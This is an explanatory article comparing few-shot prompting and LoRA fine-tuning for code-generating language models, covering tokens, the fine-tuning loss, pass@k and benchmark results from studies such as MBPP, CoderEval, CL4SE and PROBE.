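# Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning for code generation: effects on the reliability and style of programs

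## What do few-shot prompting and fine-tuning do to a model that writes code?

A large language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. After training on enough source code, it can write programs from a description in plain English. Without further adaptation, it tends to write whatever was common in its training data, but a programmer may need something else, such as code that uses an unusual library, a company's own language, or a particular naming rule. Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning both adapt the model with examples. In few-shot prompting, the user includes a few worked examples with the request, which doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers inside it. In fine-tuning, a developer changes those weights by training the model further on examples.

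Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning can both start from pairs of a request and a good program. A team with fifty such pairs could use them either way, and the choice may affect whether the resulting programs work and whether they look like the surrounding code.

### Tokens, prompts and the context window

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short strings such as `def`, `return` or a fragment of a longer name. Given a sequence of tokens, the model's weights determine the probability of each possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again until the program is complete. The same request should yield the same program each time if the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. If it draws tokens at random instead, the same request yields different programs, and a setting called temperature controls how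 often it picks less probable tokens.

The prompt is everything in the sequence before the model's first token, including instructions, examples, existing code and the request. Prompt and output together must fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once, which limits how many examples a user can supply (Freire, Andaló and Detlefsen, 2026, *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation*). This limit has risen greatly since OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, which had a window of 2,048 tokens (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). OpenAI's model page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's page for *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a million.

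Freire and colleagues generated programming exercises, each a task description with a Python solution, that average about 520 tokens. GPT-3's context window could hold three of them, with fewer than 500 tokens left for the request and the answer. GPT-6 Astra's can hold more than 1,700. Examples in a prompt still add to the cost of every request because they are sent each time. At OpenAI's list price of $10 per million input tokens, ten such exercises add about five cents per request, or half a cent if they are already cached.

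### One request under each method

Suppose a company's Python code puts the noun before the verb in function names, so that a function for reading prices is `price_parse` where most programmers would write `parse_price`. A developer wants a function that reads dates. The zero-shot version of the request contains no examples:

```python
# Turn text such as "05/12/2026" into a date.
```

In a file that already imports `datetime`, a plausible continuation is:

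```python
def parse_date(text):
    return datetime.strptime(text, "%m/%d/%Y").date()
```

The code runs, but the name follows the common habit and breaks the house rule, since nothing in the prompt hints at the rule. The few-shot version puts two finished functions in front of the same request:

```python
# Turn text such as "12.50 EUR" into a number.
def price_parse(text):
    return float(text.split()[0])

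# Turn text such as "yes" or "no" into a truth value.
def flag_parse(text):
    return text == "yes"

# Turn text such as "05/12/2026" into a date.
```

Each finished function, with its comment, is a demonstration, which pairs another task with its program. After two names of this form, the model is much more likely to write `date_parse` next. But the demonstrations don't state the rule, and they fit equally well with a rule that every function name ends in `_parse`. They also share features that nobody meant to teach, such as a one-line body and no handling of bad input. The model may pick up that broader rule or any of these features. The developer could also state the rule in a sentence, without examples, so a fair test should compare demonstrations with that instruction as well as with the bare request.

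For fine-tuning, the request becomes the first half of a training pair, and a program that somebody has approved becomes the second half:

```python
# Request (x):
# Turn text such as "05/12/2026" into a date.

# Target program (y):
def date_parse(text):
    return datetime.strptime(text, "%d/%m/%Y").date()
```

One training pair has little effect. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten pairs and reports improvements with 50 to 100, though the right number varies greatly by use. After training, the developer sends the request again with no example in the prompt. If the training has worked, the new weights make `date_parse` the more likely name.

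In zero-shot prompting, a model with weights θ receives a request x and draws a program y from p_θ(y | x). Few-shot prompting adds demonstrations d₁ and d₂ to the prompt, so the model draws from p_θ(y | d₁, d₂, x) with the same weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights to θ′, and the model then draws from p_θ′(y | x). Demonstrations therefore affect the output only while they are in the prompt. Fine-tuning affects every later request to that model, including requests that have nothing to do with parsing.

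### Demonstrations and input-output examples

The date function has another problem, and the demonstrations leave it untouched. "05/12/2026" means 5 December in most of Europe and May 12 in the United States, and the zero-shot code above followed the American reading. One line settles the matter:

```python
assert date_parse("05/12/2026") == date(2026, 12, 5)
```

This is an input-output example, which gives a sample input for the function the developer wants and the result it should return. It specifies what the function must do but carries almost no information about how the company writes code. It reveals the right name for this function, but the next function would need its own example.

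Researchers use "few-shot" for both kinds of example. Freire and colleagues mean task-solution pairs from other exercises, and the survey *How to Ask the AI* (2026) describes code exemplars that steer a model toward particular patterns, APIs and framework conventions. By contrast, *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) adds two input-output pairs for the requested function. *Does Few-Shot Learning Help LLM Performance in Code Synthesis?* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) also uses input-output pairs. For instance, it follows the description "return a list with elements incremented by 1" with an example in which `[1,2,3]` should give `[2,3,4]`. The paper notes that this differs from ordinary in-context learning, because the model has to turn a description into a program while the example turns one list into another. Existing techniques for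 choosing in-context examples do not carry over.

Studies that disagree about whether few-shot prompting helps may have tested different things. An input-output example should help mostly where the task description leaves something unspecified, and the example has to be correct. Rudyk and colleagues reused a dataset of 221 tasks but dropped three because their examples lacked a defined input and output or contained wrong information.

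"Zero-shot" can mislead in a similar way. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 Python problems, the HumanEval benchmark, to test OpenAI's Codex model. Each problem describes its function in a docstring, which is documentation inside the function, and many of these docstrings contain input-output examples. A zero-shot score on HumanEval is therefore often a few-shot score in Xu and colleagues' sense.

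### What fine-tuning minimises

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights so as to make the target programs more probable. For one training pair, the quantity it reduces, the loss, is

```
L(θ) = − Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)
```

Here y_t is token number t of the target program and y_<t are the tokens before it. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the same objective with the sign reversed and maximises it over all pairs in the training set. The sum covers only the target program's tokens, so the request x conditions every prediction but adds no term of its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model should learn to produce responses, not to predict what users will ask. Otherwise this is the same loss that developers use in pretraining, the initial training on very large amounts of text.

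Some invented numbers make the formula concrete. Say that before fine-tuning the model gives `date` a probability of 0.02 as the start of the function's name, because it strongly favours `parse`. That one token contributes −ln 0.02 = 3.91 to the loss. Thirty other tokens with a probability of 0.95 each contribute 1.54 between them. The name therefore gets a far stronger push than any of those thirty. Now take the `%d` in the date format, and let its probability be 0.5. It contributes only 0.69, although an error there would swap days and months, while an error in the name would merely break a convention. The size of a token's term depends on how improbable the token was, and the consequences of getting it wrong do not enter. (Fine-tuning can also score programs by running tests on them, which does bring the consequences in.)

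This kind of training therefore does not distinguish style from correctness. It makes any pattern that recurs in the target programs more likely, whether a naming rule or a bug. It also treats a working program that differs from the target as an error.

There is some evidence that the conventional fine-tuning loss, which weights all target tokens equally and gives prompt tokens no weight, is not the best one. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found in experiments on five language models that giving prompt tokens a low to moderate weight worked better, though it studied instruction-following in general. For code, *CODEBLOCK* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the loss to only about 6.9% of the response tokens and matched or beat training on all of them in five model settings. It selected complete units, such as an assignment or a return expression. Selecting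 the same number of code tokens in isolation lowered the average score over four benchmarks by 11.7 points on the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. If such results hold for larger models, comparisons that use the conventional loss somewhat understate what fine-tuning can do.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each adapted version is a complete new copy of the model. Hu and colleagues, at Microsoft, proposed LoRA (low-rank adaptation) as a cheaper way. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, and for one such matrix W the adapted version is

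```
W' = W + (α/r) BA
```

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the developer picks, and the constant α sets the scale of the correction. B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from the original model. After training, the developer can add the correction to W, and the merged model runs as fast as the original.

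*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained values for each matrix as r(d + k). For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and r = 16, this is 16 × 8192 = 131,072 values, just under 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. For GPT-3, with r = 4 and only some of the matrices adapted, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each adapted version from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred versions then take about 354 GB, including the shared original, compared with 35 TB for full copies. QLoRA also keeps the frozen weights compressed during training.

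This saving could in principle limit what the model learns, because the correction can only have rank r, however much data there is. Hu and colleagues suspected that adapting a model needs only low-rank changes, and a rank of one or two was enough in their GPT-3 experiments, which covered tasks like turning questions into SQL queries and summarising conversations. It is less clear that such a low rank would be enough for a model that has to learn an unfamiliar library, and some users of LoRA choose much higher ranks. Freire and colleagues report results with r = 128, which meant training 57.4 million values for StarCoder-1B, a code model with about a billion weights.

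Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, or a provider willing to train them for a customer. OpenAI is phasing out that service. Since May 7, 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there cannot start, and on July 2 OpenAI extended the restriction to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. GPT-6 Astra does not support fine-tuning.

### Counting the programs that pass

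Most studies of either method report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests of a task. One could generate k programs for each task and see, but the result would be noisy. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n (they used 200), count the c programs that pass, and compute

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. If n = 10 and c = 3, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@5 as 1 − (1 − 0.30)⁵, which gives 0.83, is biased.

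The same ten programs thus score 0.30 or 0.92 depending on k, so two results are comparable only if they use the same k. A score at a high k is also useful only when there is a way to tell which program passed. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra fine-tuning on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with a single sample. It solved 77.5% with 100 samples and the unit tests to pick out a good one. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability, without using the tests, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain from sampling more depended on having the tests.

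Benchmarks test a program on a handful of inputs, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem in HumanEval, so scores depend heavily on how good the tests are, as *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) stresses. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of weak tests by writing harder ones for 50 problems. Their model solved 33 of these problems under the ordinary tests and 29 under the harder ones as well, which suggests that about 12% of the apparent solutions were wrong. One task asked for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every solution deleted all occurrences and still passed, because no test string contained the character more than twice. Another task asked for a function that checks whether a number is a Woodall number, a member of the sequence 1,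 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on. The prompt contained three input-output examples, with 383 as the only positive case, and the model produced a function that returned true only for 383. It passed because the researchers scored it on the same three examples.

Even perfect tests would leave much about a program unmeasured. A function behaves the same whether it is named `parse_date` or `date_parse`, and a program with a security hole passes unless a test checks for it. Freire and colleagues list coding style, structure and API use among what benchmarks may overlook. Comparing a program with a reference solution captures some of these qualities but is a poor way to judge correctness. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores, which measure shared runs of tokens, and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

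### The first comparisons

Few-shot prompting became a standard method with GPT-3 in 2020. Brown and colleagues tested the model on more than two dozen language datasets, typically with 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit. They left fine-tuning it to future work, partly because fine-tuning usually took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task. GPT-3 could write simple programs, but it solved none of the problems in HumanEval. In 2021, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 159 GB of Python from GitHub, far more data than a team would use to teach a model its own coding conventions. The resulting model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one sample per problem. Also in 2021, Austin and colleagues at Google tried both methods on one set of problems, with a training set that a small team could have written by hand.

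"Program Synthesis with Large Language Models" tests models with 244 million to 137 billion parameters on Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a benchmark of 974 short Python tasks, each with a one-sentence description and three tests. It uses 10 problems as few-shot demonstrations, 374 for fine-tuning and 500 for testing. Each model wrote 80 programs per test problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of them passed (equivalent to pass@80). With few-shot prompting, the largest model solved 59.6% of the problems. Fine-tuning for only 100 steps added about 10 percentage points for most model sizes.

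The prompts contained demonstrations and also the three tests for the requested function, so the study used both kinds of example and could vary each by itself. The number of demonstrations had the following effect on the largest model:

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Problems solved by any of 80 programs | Share of all programs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 55.2% | 15.3% |
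| 2 | 59.0% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 58.4% | 16.8% |

Most of the gain came with the first demonstration. But the prompts without demonstrations gave only the function name, so part of that gain may have come from other information they lacked. Input-output examples mattered much less, and the model solved just three more problems with three of them in the prompt than with one. The choice of demonstrations mattered a lot. The model solved about 60% of the problems with one set and far fewer with many others, and failed programs often referred to data structures from the demonstrations. The total rose to 66.4% when a problem counted as solved if the model solved it with any of the sets. The gap between a lucky and an unlucky prompt may therefore have been about as large as the gap between prompting and fine-tuning. The right-hand column shows that a model that solves 59% of the problems in this sense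 writes a working program about one time in seven.

Fine-tuning had a much larger advantage on a second benchmark, MathQA-Python, which asks for short programs that solve mathematical word problems. It scored 83.8%, compared with 33.4% for few-shot prompting. The prompt contained four demonstrations, and the training set contained 19,209 problems. The training set was larger than the first benchmark's, but the tasks also differ. MathQA solutions are mostly straight-line arithmetic in a uniform format, which may be easy to learn from thousands of examples.

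The two methods did not receive the same number of examples in either case, and in 2021 they hardly could have. An experimenter can now use the same examples for prompting and fine-tuning, since the 374 MBPP training problems, whose solutions average under seven lines, would fit easily into a million-token window. The models tested had also seen code only where it appeared on web pages, because their training data did not specifically include source files, and a model trained on more code might need either method less.

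## When do examples in the prompt make programs more correct?

A single example in the prompt seemed to help Google's 2021 model considerably. Later models were trained on far more code, and the effect of examples on them varies widely. In the experiments below, all on widely used languages and with unchanged weights, the largest gain is almost 15 percentage points and the largest loss is 30. Much depends on whether the examples contain information missing from the request, and on how well they match the task.

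### Input-output examples

Rudyk and colleagues tested the effect of putting two input-output examples in the prompt. The tasks were to write Python functions from open-source projects, many of which rely on other code in the project. Their zero-shot prompt contained little more than the task description. They ran five kinds of prompt three times on each of 218 tasks with each of six models, which gave 19,620 responses. The models were three pairs of an older and a newer model. They dropped 23 tasks where at least one response had no usable code, leaving 195. The table gives the average number of these tasks that each model solved per run.

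| Model | No examples | Two examples | Examples with right and wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 81.7 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.7 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 79.3 | 88.7 | 89.0 |

Two plain examples improved the results of GPT-4o, the newest GPT model in the study, in all three runs, but only by about a quarter as much as they improved those of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that prompting techniques "age" in the GPT family, because newer models have already learned in training what the prompt used to provide, while Qwen models still benefit substantially.

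The counts support this only weakly. Qwen2 solved fewer tasks with examples than without, and Qwen2.5 gained fewer than two tasks. Mistral-Large gained more than the older and much smaller Mistral-7B. The study partly replicates an earlier one by Khojah and colleagues, in which examples raised GPT-4o's score on the same 195 tasks from 47.7% to 51.6%. That gain of seven or eight tasks is close to what GPT-3.5-Turbo gained in the replication. Repeating the experiment with GPT-4o therefore changed the result almost as much as switching models did.

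Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, found that adding one input-output example to the prompt had practically no effect on correctness. They tested six models on 1,651 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. Pass@1 changed by 0.00 on average, and by no more than 0.01 for any model or language. The models had plenty of room to improve, since even the best, GPT-4.1-mini, solved at most about 70% of the problems in any language. The authors attribute the result to their prompts, which already described the input and output formats in detail. An example then mostly repeats the request and does little to help the model find an algorithm. Error messages gave the models new information, and letting them use it to revise a failed program up to twice raised pass@1 by 0.05, mainly because fewer programs failed to compile.

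PROBE saves space by using each problem's smallest test as the example, which may have been an unlucky choice. Xu and colleagues measured how much a single input-output example changes the probability of the reference solution. They report this probability as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 3 corresponds to choosing between three equally likely tokens at every step, and a lower perplexity means the solution is more probable. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, a typical example made little difference for the model CodeLlama-7B, but the best example for each problem made the solution much more probable. Perplexity was 3.21 without examples, 3.35 on average with one, and 1.76 with the best one.

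For a function that finds the prime factors of a number, these were the best and the worst example:

```python
factorize(1000) == [2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5]   # best
factorize(83) == [83]                   # worst
```

The best example shows that factors should be listed in ascending order, with repeated factors listed each time they occur. The worst example is consistent with many incorrect functions, including one that returns its input in a list.

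Still, a poor choice of example probably doesn't explain the null result in PROBE. In preliminary runs, Nogueira and colleagues varied which examples they used and how many they included, from one to three, and neither made a meaningful difference. PROBE's complete problem statements seem the better explanation, since most models did gain from examples on the tasks of Rudyk and colleagues, which came with less information.

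### When demonstrations lower the score

A demonstration introduces another task and somebody else's code, so it can mislead a model as well as inform it. Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, tested four models on 230 Java and 230 Python functions from CoderEval, the benchmark from which Rudyk and colleagues' tasks also derive. Each model worked without demonstrations, with three fixed ones that were the same for every task, and with three that software retrieved for each task. They also varied the system prompt, the general instruction that comes before the user's request. With the simplest system prompt and greedy decoding, the models solved the following shares of the Java tasks:

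| Model | No demonstrations | Three fixed | Three retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 32.61% | 29.57% | 26.09% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.61% | 13.04% | 12.17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37.39% | 6.96% | 17.83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.57% | 14.35% | 26.09% |

With the fixed demonstrations, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 91 solved tasks to 33, and the largest Qwen model fell from 86 to 16. Retrieval recovered almost half of the loss for GPT-OSS-20B, about a third for the 32B model and none for the 7B model. In Python, by contrast, no model's score changed by more than two points.

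A more specific system prompt reversed much of the drop in score. With retrieved demonstrations, adding a one-sentence instruction to adhere strictly to the function signature, parameters and output type in the description raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 26.09% to 36.96%. The best system prompt for retrieved demonstrations, which also included instructions to handle errors and reason privately step by step, reached 40.87%, compared with the best zero-shot score of 42.17%. Without demonstrations, the one-sentence instruction added less than three points, which was not statistically significant. It therefore seems to have worked mostly by counteracting the demonstrations, which may have led the model to write methods with the wrong interface.

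Cheng and Mastropaolo suggest that large code models already have strong tendencies in how they write Java, and that unfiltered examples introduce competing conventions. This fits the Qwen results with fixed demonstrations, where the loss grew from 3 points in the smallest model to 30 in the largest. Larger models may simply have imitated the examples more closely. The evidence is indirect, however, because the only failure that Cheng and Mastropaolo examine line by line comes from the zero-shot setting.

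How much the loss matters depends on how many programs a developer can test. With five attempts per task at temperature 1, GPT-OSS-20B solved 48.70% of the Java tasks without demonstrations, 45.65% with fixed ones and 46.52% with retrieved ones. With demonstrations, it could still write most of the correct programs, but its first attempt was less likely to be correct. Five attempts helped less for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which solved 42.61% of the tasks without demonstrations and 22.17% with fixed ones.

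### How software selects demonstrations

Retrieval searches a pool of solved tasks for those most useful for a new request. The simplest methods compare words. BM25, a standard formula in text search, scores each description in the pool by the words it shares with the request, and gives rare words more weight. But two descriptions can share wording without needing similar code. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model-Aware In-Context Learning for Code Generation*, give the example of a request for a function that checks whether a number is greater than the elements of an array. One of BM25's top three matches was a function that checks whether two lines are parallel. Its description shares "check whether" and "given" with the request, but the function doesn't go through an array.

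Embeddings are meant to capture meaning instead. A small separate model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The software computes the vectors for the pool once. For each request, it computes one more vector, takes the cosine of the angle between it and each vector in the pool, and picks the tasks with the highest values. Cheng and Mastropaolo retrieved demonstrations this way from a pool of 100,000 examples per language. The method can match "list" with "array", but it still selects tasks by how similar their descriptions are, and the retrieved programs may not make the new one easier to write.

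The method of Li and colleagues, called LAIL, uses the language model itself to answer that question. It works as follows:

1. For each task in a training set, BM25 draws up a shortlist of other tasks that might serve as demonstrations.
2. The language model reads one candidate together with the task, and the software records how probable this makes the task's known solution.
3. The candidates with the highest scores become positive examples and those with the lowest become negative ones. The developer then trains a small retrieval model that moves the vector of each task towards its positive examples and away from its negative ones.
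4. For a new request, whose solution nobody knows yet, the software searches by cosine as before, but with the new vectors.

The score in the second step is

```
M = (1/|y|) Σ_t log p(y_t | x_e, y_e, x, y_<t)
```

Here x is the task, y its known solution with |y| tokens, and (x_e, y_e) the candidate demonstration. Apart from the sign and the average over tokens, this is the fine-tuning loss from the previous section with a demonstration added to the prompt. LAIL makes the solution more probable by changing the demonstration instead of the weights. Scoring every pair in a training set of 384 tasks would take about 147,000 runs of the model, and a shortlist of 50 candidates per task would reduce that to 19,200.

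Li and colleagues tested their retrieval model on three datasets of short Java, Python and C++ problems. It improved pass@1 over the best earlier methods of selecting examples by 5% to 12% with CodeGen, an open model with 16 billion weights, and by 3% to 4% with GPT-3.5. The retrieval model also worked across language models and datasets, so it must have learned something about which tasks resemble each other in general, beyond the tendencies of one model.

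A related method from Xu and colleagues chooses the input-output examples to which the model assigns the lowest probability, on the assumption that an example the model could have predicted adds little. Unlike LAIL's scoring step, this method needs no known solutions. It raised CodeLlama-7B's pass@1 on HumanEval+ by 5.7% on average, but the test set was only a fifth of the benchmark's 164 problems, so the gain amounts to about two problems.

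Similarity search may pick the test task itself as the most similar task in the pool, and an evaluation that allows this measures copying. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL4SE*, excluded the target task from the search, along with anything dated later. A company that searches its own code for examples has no reason to exclude anything, because it wants to find existing solutions. Its results may therefore be better than a careful benchmark suggests.

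### Explanations and the number of examples

CL4SE covers several software tasks. For code generation, it uses 636 problems from the programming site LeetCode, chosen because the model Qwen3-32B failed them most often. The examples in the prompt come with or without an explanation of how the solution works. The researchers compiled these explanations from official solutions and user discussions. The table shows pass@1 with no examples, with unexplained examples, and with one to five explained examples.

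| Model | None | Unexplained | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 78.5% | 78.0% | 76.7% | 78.1% | 75.5% | 75.0% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.9% | 72.3% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 75.9% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 70.1% | 69.3% | 71.7% | 71.2% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| Qwen-Coder-Plus | 53.5% | 59.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 58.7% | 59.0% | 59.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 50.2% | 61.5% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 61.2% |

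The three models with the lowest zero-shot scores gained between 6 and 15 points, and most of that gain came from adding examples, whether or not they were explained. Compared with its zero-shot score, DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.6 points lower with unexplained examples but 4.1 points higher with one explained example. Its headline gain of 5.72 points compares explained with unexplained examples, so it overstates what a developer who currently uses no examples would gain. The comparison may also slightly favor explanations, because CL4SE reports each model's best result over the five example counts for explained examples.

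Qwen3-Max, the strongest model, did slightly worse with examples than without, at every number of examples tested. It solved only two fewer of the 636 problems with two examples, but 22 fewer with four.

More examples rarely helped. Four of the five models did as well with one or two examples as with any larger number, and GPT-OSS-120B peaked at four. Most differences between neighbouring counts could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell steadily from 64.8% to 61.2%, plausibly because the extra examples distracted the model. For input-output examples, Xu and colleagues found that the probability of the reference solution rose up to about six examples and then levelled off. CodeLlama-7B took about twice as long with ten examples as with none. A developer could reasonably start with one or two well-matched examples and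 add more only if a test on the team's own tasks shows a gain.

### Order and copying

The order of the examples could matter because the last one is right next to the request, but these studies provide little evidence of how large the effect is for code. Xu and colleagues score each input-output example separately and assume that its value doesn't depend on the others, so their method can't account for order. The LAIL paper sorts demonstrations by similarity, but its text describes similarity as decreasing along the prompt, while the accompanying inequality has it increasing. When comparing two sets of examples, trying each set in more than one order helps separate the effect of selection from the effect of order.

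Copying is easier to observe, and the failed programs in Google's 2021 experiments showed signs of it. Retrieval may increase this risk, because a model shown a similar task with one crucial difference may reproduce the old solution and miss the difference. The source of the examples also matters. Cheng and Mastropaolo retrieved Java examples from a general collection of code, while their test functions belonged to specific projects with their own classes and fields. In CL4SE, both the examples and the test problems came from LeetCode. GPT-OSS-20B lost 13 points with retrieved examples in the Java experiment, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B gained 8 to 12 points on LeetCode. The two experiments also differ in model size and in their use of explanations, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a pool of closely related tasks would plausibly help more than a large general one.

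### Can the model already do the task, or are the examples bad?

When examples improve correctness only slightly, two common explanations are that the model can already do the task without them and that the examples were badly chosen. Better examples should help only in the second case.

Qwen3-Max fits the first explanation best. It had the highest zero-shot score in CL4SE and didn't exceed that score when the examples were explained. DeepSeek-V3's zero-shot score was less than five points lower, but its score fell with unexplained examples and rose with explained ones, which suggests that the content of the examples mattered. GPT-4o shows a similar pattern in the experiment by Rudyk and colleagues. It gained 2.3 tasks from plain input-output pairs and 7.7 from a prompt that added correct and incorrect explanations. The incorrect explanations were correct ones with the names and numbers shuffled.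 That prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the same request without examples lowered GPT-4o's score slightly. GPT-4o therefore seems to have still benefited from examples, although plain ones helped little.

Bad examples can also lower the scores of models that are already good at a task. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had the second-best zero-shot score in the Java experiment, but its score fell the most when examples were added. If capable models simply didn't need examples, its score should have stayed about the same.

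Neither explanation fits PROBE very well. The models there failed many problems, so they couldn't already do the task, and changing the examples in preliminary runs didn't help. A more useful distinction is between knowing what a program should do and being able to write it. Input-output examples mainly show what the program should do, which the problem statements in PROBE had already explained. A demonstration can also show a technique or the expected form of an answer. Form may have mattered in CL4SE, where GPT-OSS-120B without examples solved 57% of the problems that LeetCode labels easy and 64% of those it labels medium. Adding one explained example raised the rate by 16 points on easy problems and 6 points on medium ones. A lack of algorithmic skill would not easily explain worse results on easy problems, although the problems were selected because another model had failed them, which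 may have distorted the labels.

All the models in these experiments were released before 2026, so any conclusion about current ones such as GPT-6 Astra is an extrapolation. Models that reason at length before answering probably have less need for examples that demonstrate technique. Rudyk and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which the early reasoning model o1-mini often did at least as well with a simple zero-shot instruction as with elaborate prompts. But a more capable model still lacks any information missing from the request, such as whether a company writes the day or the month first in dates.

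## Which yields more working programs when both are tried on the same task?

Freire and colleagues compared few-shot prompting and fine-tuning on the same two base models with the same examples, then ran the resulting programs on tests. Fine-tuning was clearly better when the weaker model had to use the machine-learning library Scikit-learn. On general Python, the stronger model did about equally well with either method. Fine-tuning leads more consistently in other comparisons, but most measure how closely a program resembles a reference solution, and one uses different base models for the two methods.

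### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of fine-tuning and prompting needs the same base model and the same pool of examples for both. If fine-tuning solves 45 of 100 tasks and prompting solves 40, but they started from different base models, the gap may only show which model was better. A prompt usually holds a few examples while training can go through thousands, but retrieval can at least choose the prompt's examples from the whole pool.

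Each method should also get a reasonable amount of tuning. For prompting, this means trying different numbers of examples, ways of choosing them and wordings of the instruction. When GPT-OSS-20B was given fixed examples in the Java experiment by Cheng and Mastropaolo, replacing the simplest system prompt with the best one multiplied its odds of writing a correct program by about five. A fine-tuned model might have looked far better than the simplest prompt because of a problem that a few sentences of instruction could fix. For fine-tuning, the choices include the learning rate, the LoRA rank and when to stop. Experimenters should make all these choices on tasks separate from the test tasks, because picking the setting with the best test score makes it look better than it is.

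Finally, the comparison needs enough test tasks. The difference in tasks solved depends only on those that one method solves and the other fails. If there are D of these and the methods are equally good, each is a coin toss, and the difference has a standard deviation of √D. With 25 such tasks, two equally good methods will differ by at least five about 42% of the time, so a result of 45 to 40 could easily be luck.

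### Two small models and 20,000 exercises

Freire and colleagues tested two open code models with roughly a billion weights each, StarCoder-1B and DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, on general Python, Scikit-learn, and the computer-vision library OpenCV. GPT-4o wrote about 21,600 exercises with solutions for each of the three domains, at a cost of about $374 in total. The researchers varied the topic, difficulty and professional setting of the exercises. One, for example, asks for a function that counts the nucleotides in a DNA strand. Software then removed exercises whose code wasn't valid Python or referred to library functions that don't exist, which left at least 92% in each domain. Neither check runs the program, so some of the remaining solutions could be wrong.

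All three methods used the same set of about 20,000 exercises per domain. Few-shot prompting used three fixed examples, retrieval used up to three similar ones, and LoRA trained on the whole set. The pass@1 scores come from the 164 HumanEval problems and from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that call libraries. BigCodeBench had 152 tasks for Scikit-learn and 10 for OpenCV. Similarity is the cosine between embeddings of the generated program and the reference solution, scaled to a maximum of 100.

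| Model and method | Python pass@1 | Python similarity | Scikit-learn pass@1 | Scikit-learn similarity | OpenCV pass@1 | OpenCV similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, no examples | 16.0% | 73.6 | 13.2% | 62.8 | 0% | 79.4 |
| StarCoder, three fixed | 14.6% | 75.8 | 3.9% | 68.0 | 10% | 81.1 |
| StarCoder, retrieved | 14.0% | 80.9 | 4.6% | 74.5 | 0% | 87.6 |
| StarCoder, LoRA | 18.3% | 87.1 | 20.4% | 77.5 | 20% | 87.1 |
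| DeepSeekCoder, no examples | 30.5% | 84.2 | 32.9% | 73.2 | 20% | 85.9 |
| DeepSeekCoder, three fixed | 39.0% | 82.2 | 28.9% | 74.5 | 0% | 86.4 |
| DeepSeekCoder, retrieved | 39.6% | 85.6 | 29.6% | 78.5 | 20% | 88.2 |
| DeepSeekCoder, LoRA | 38.4% | 88.2 | 33.9% | 81.9 | 50% | 90.9 |

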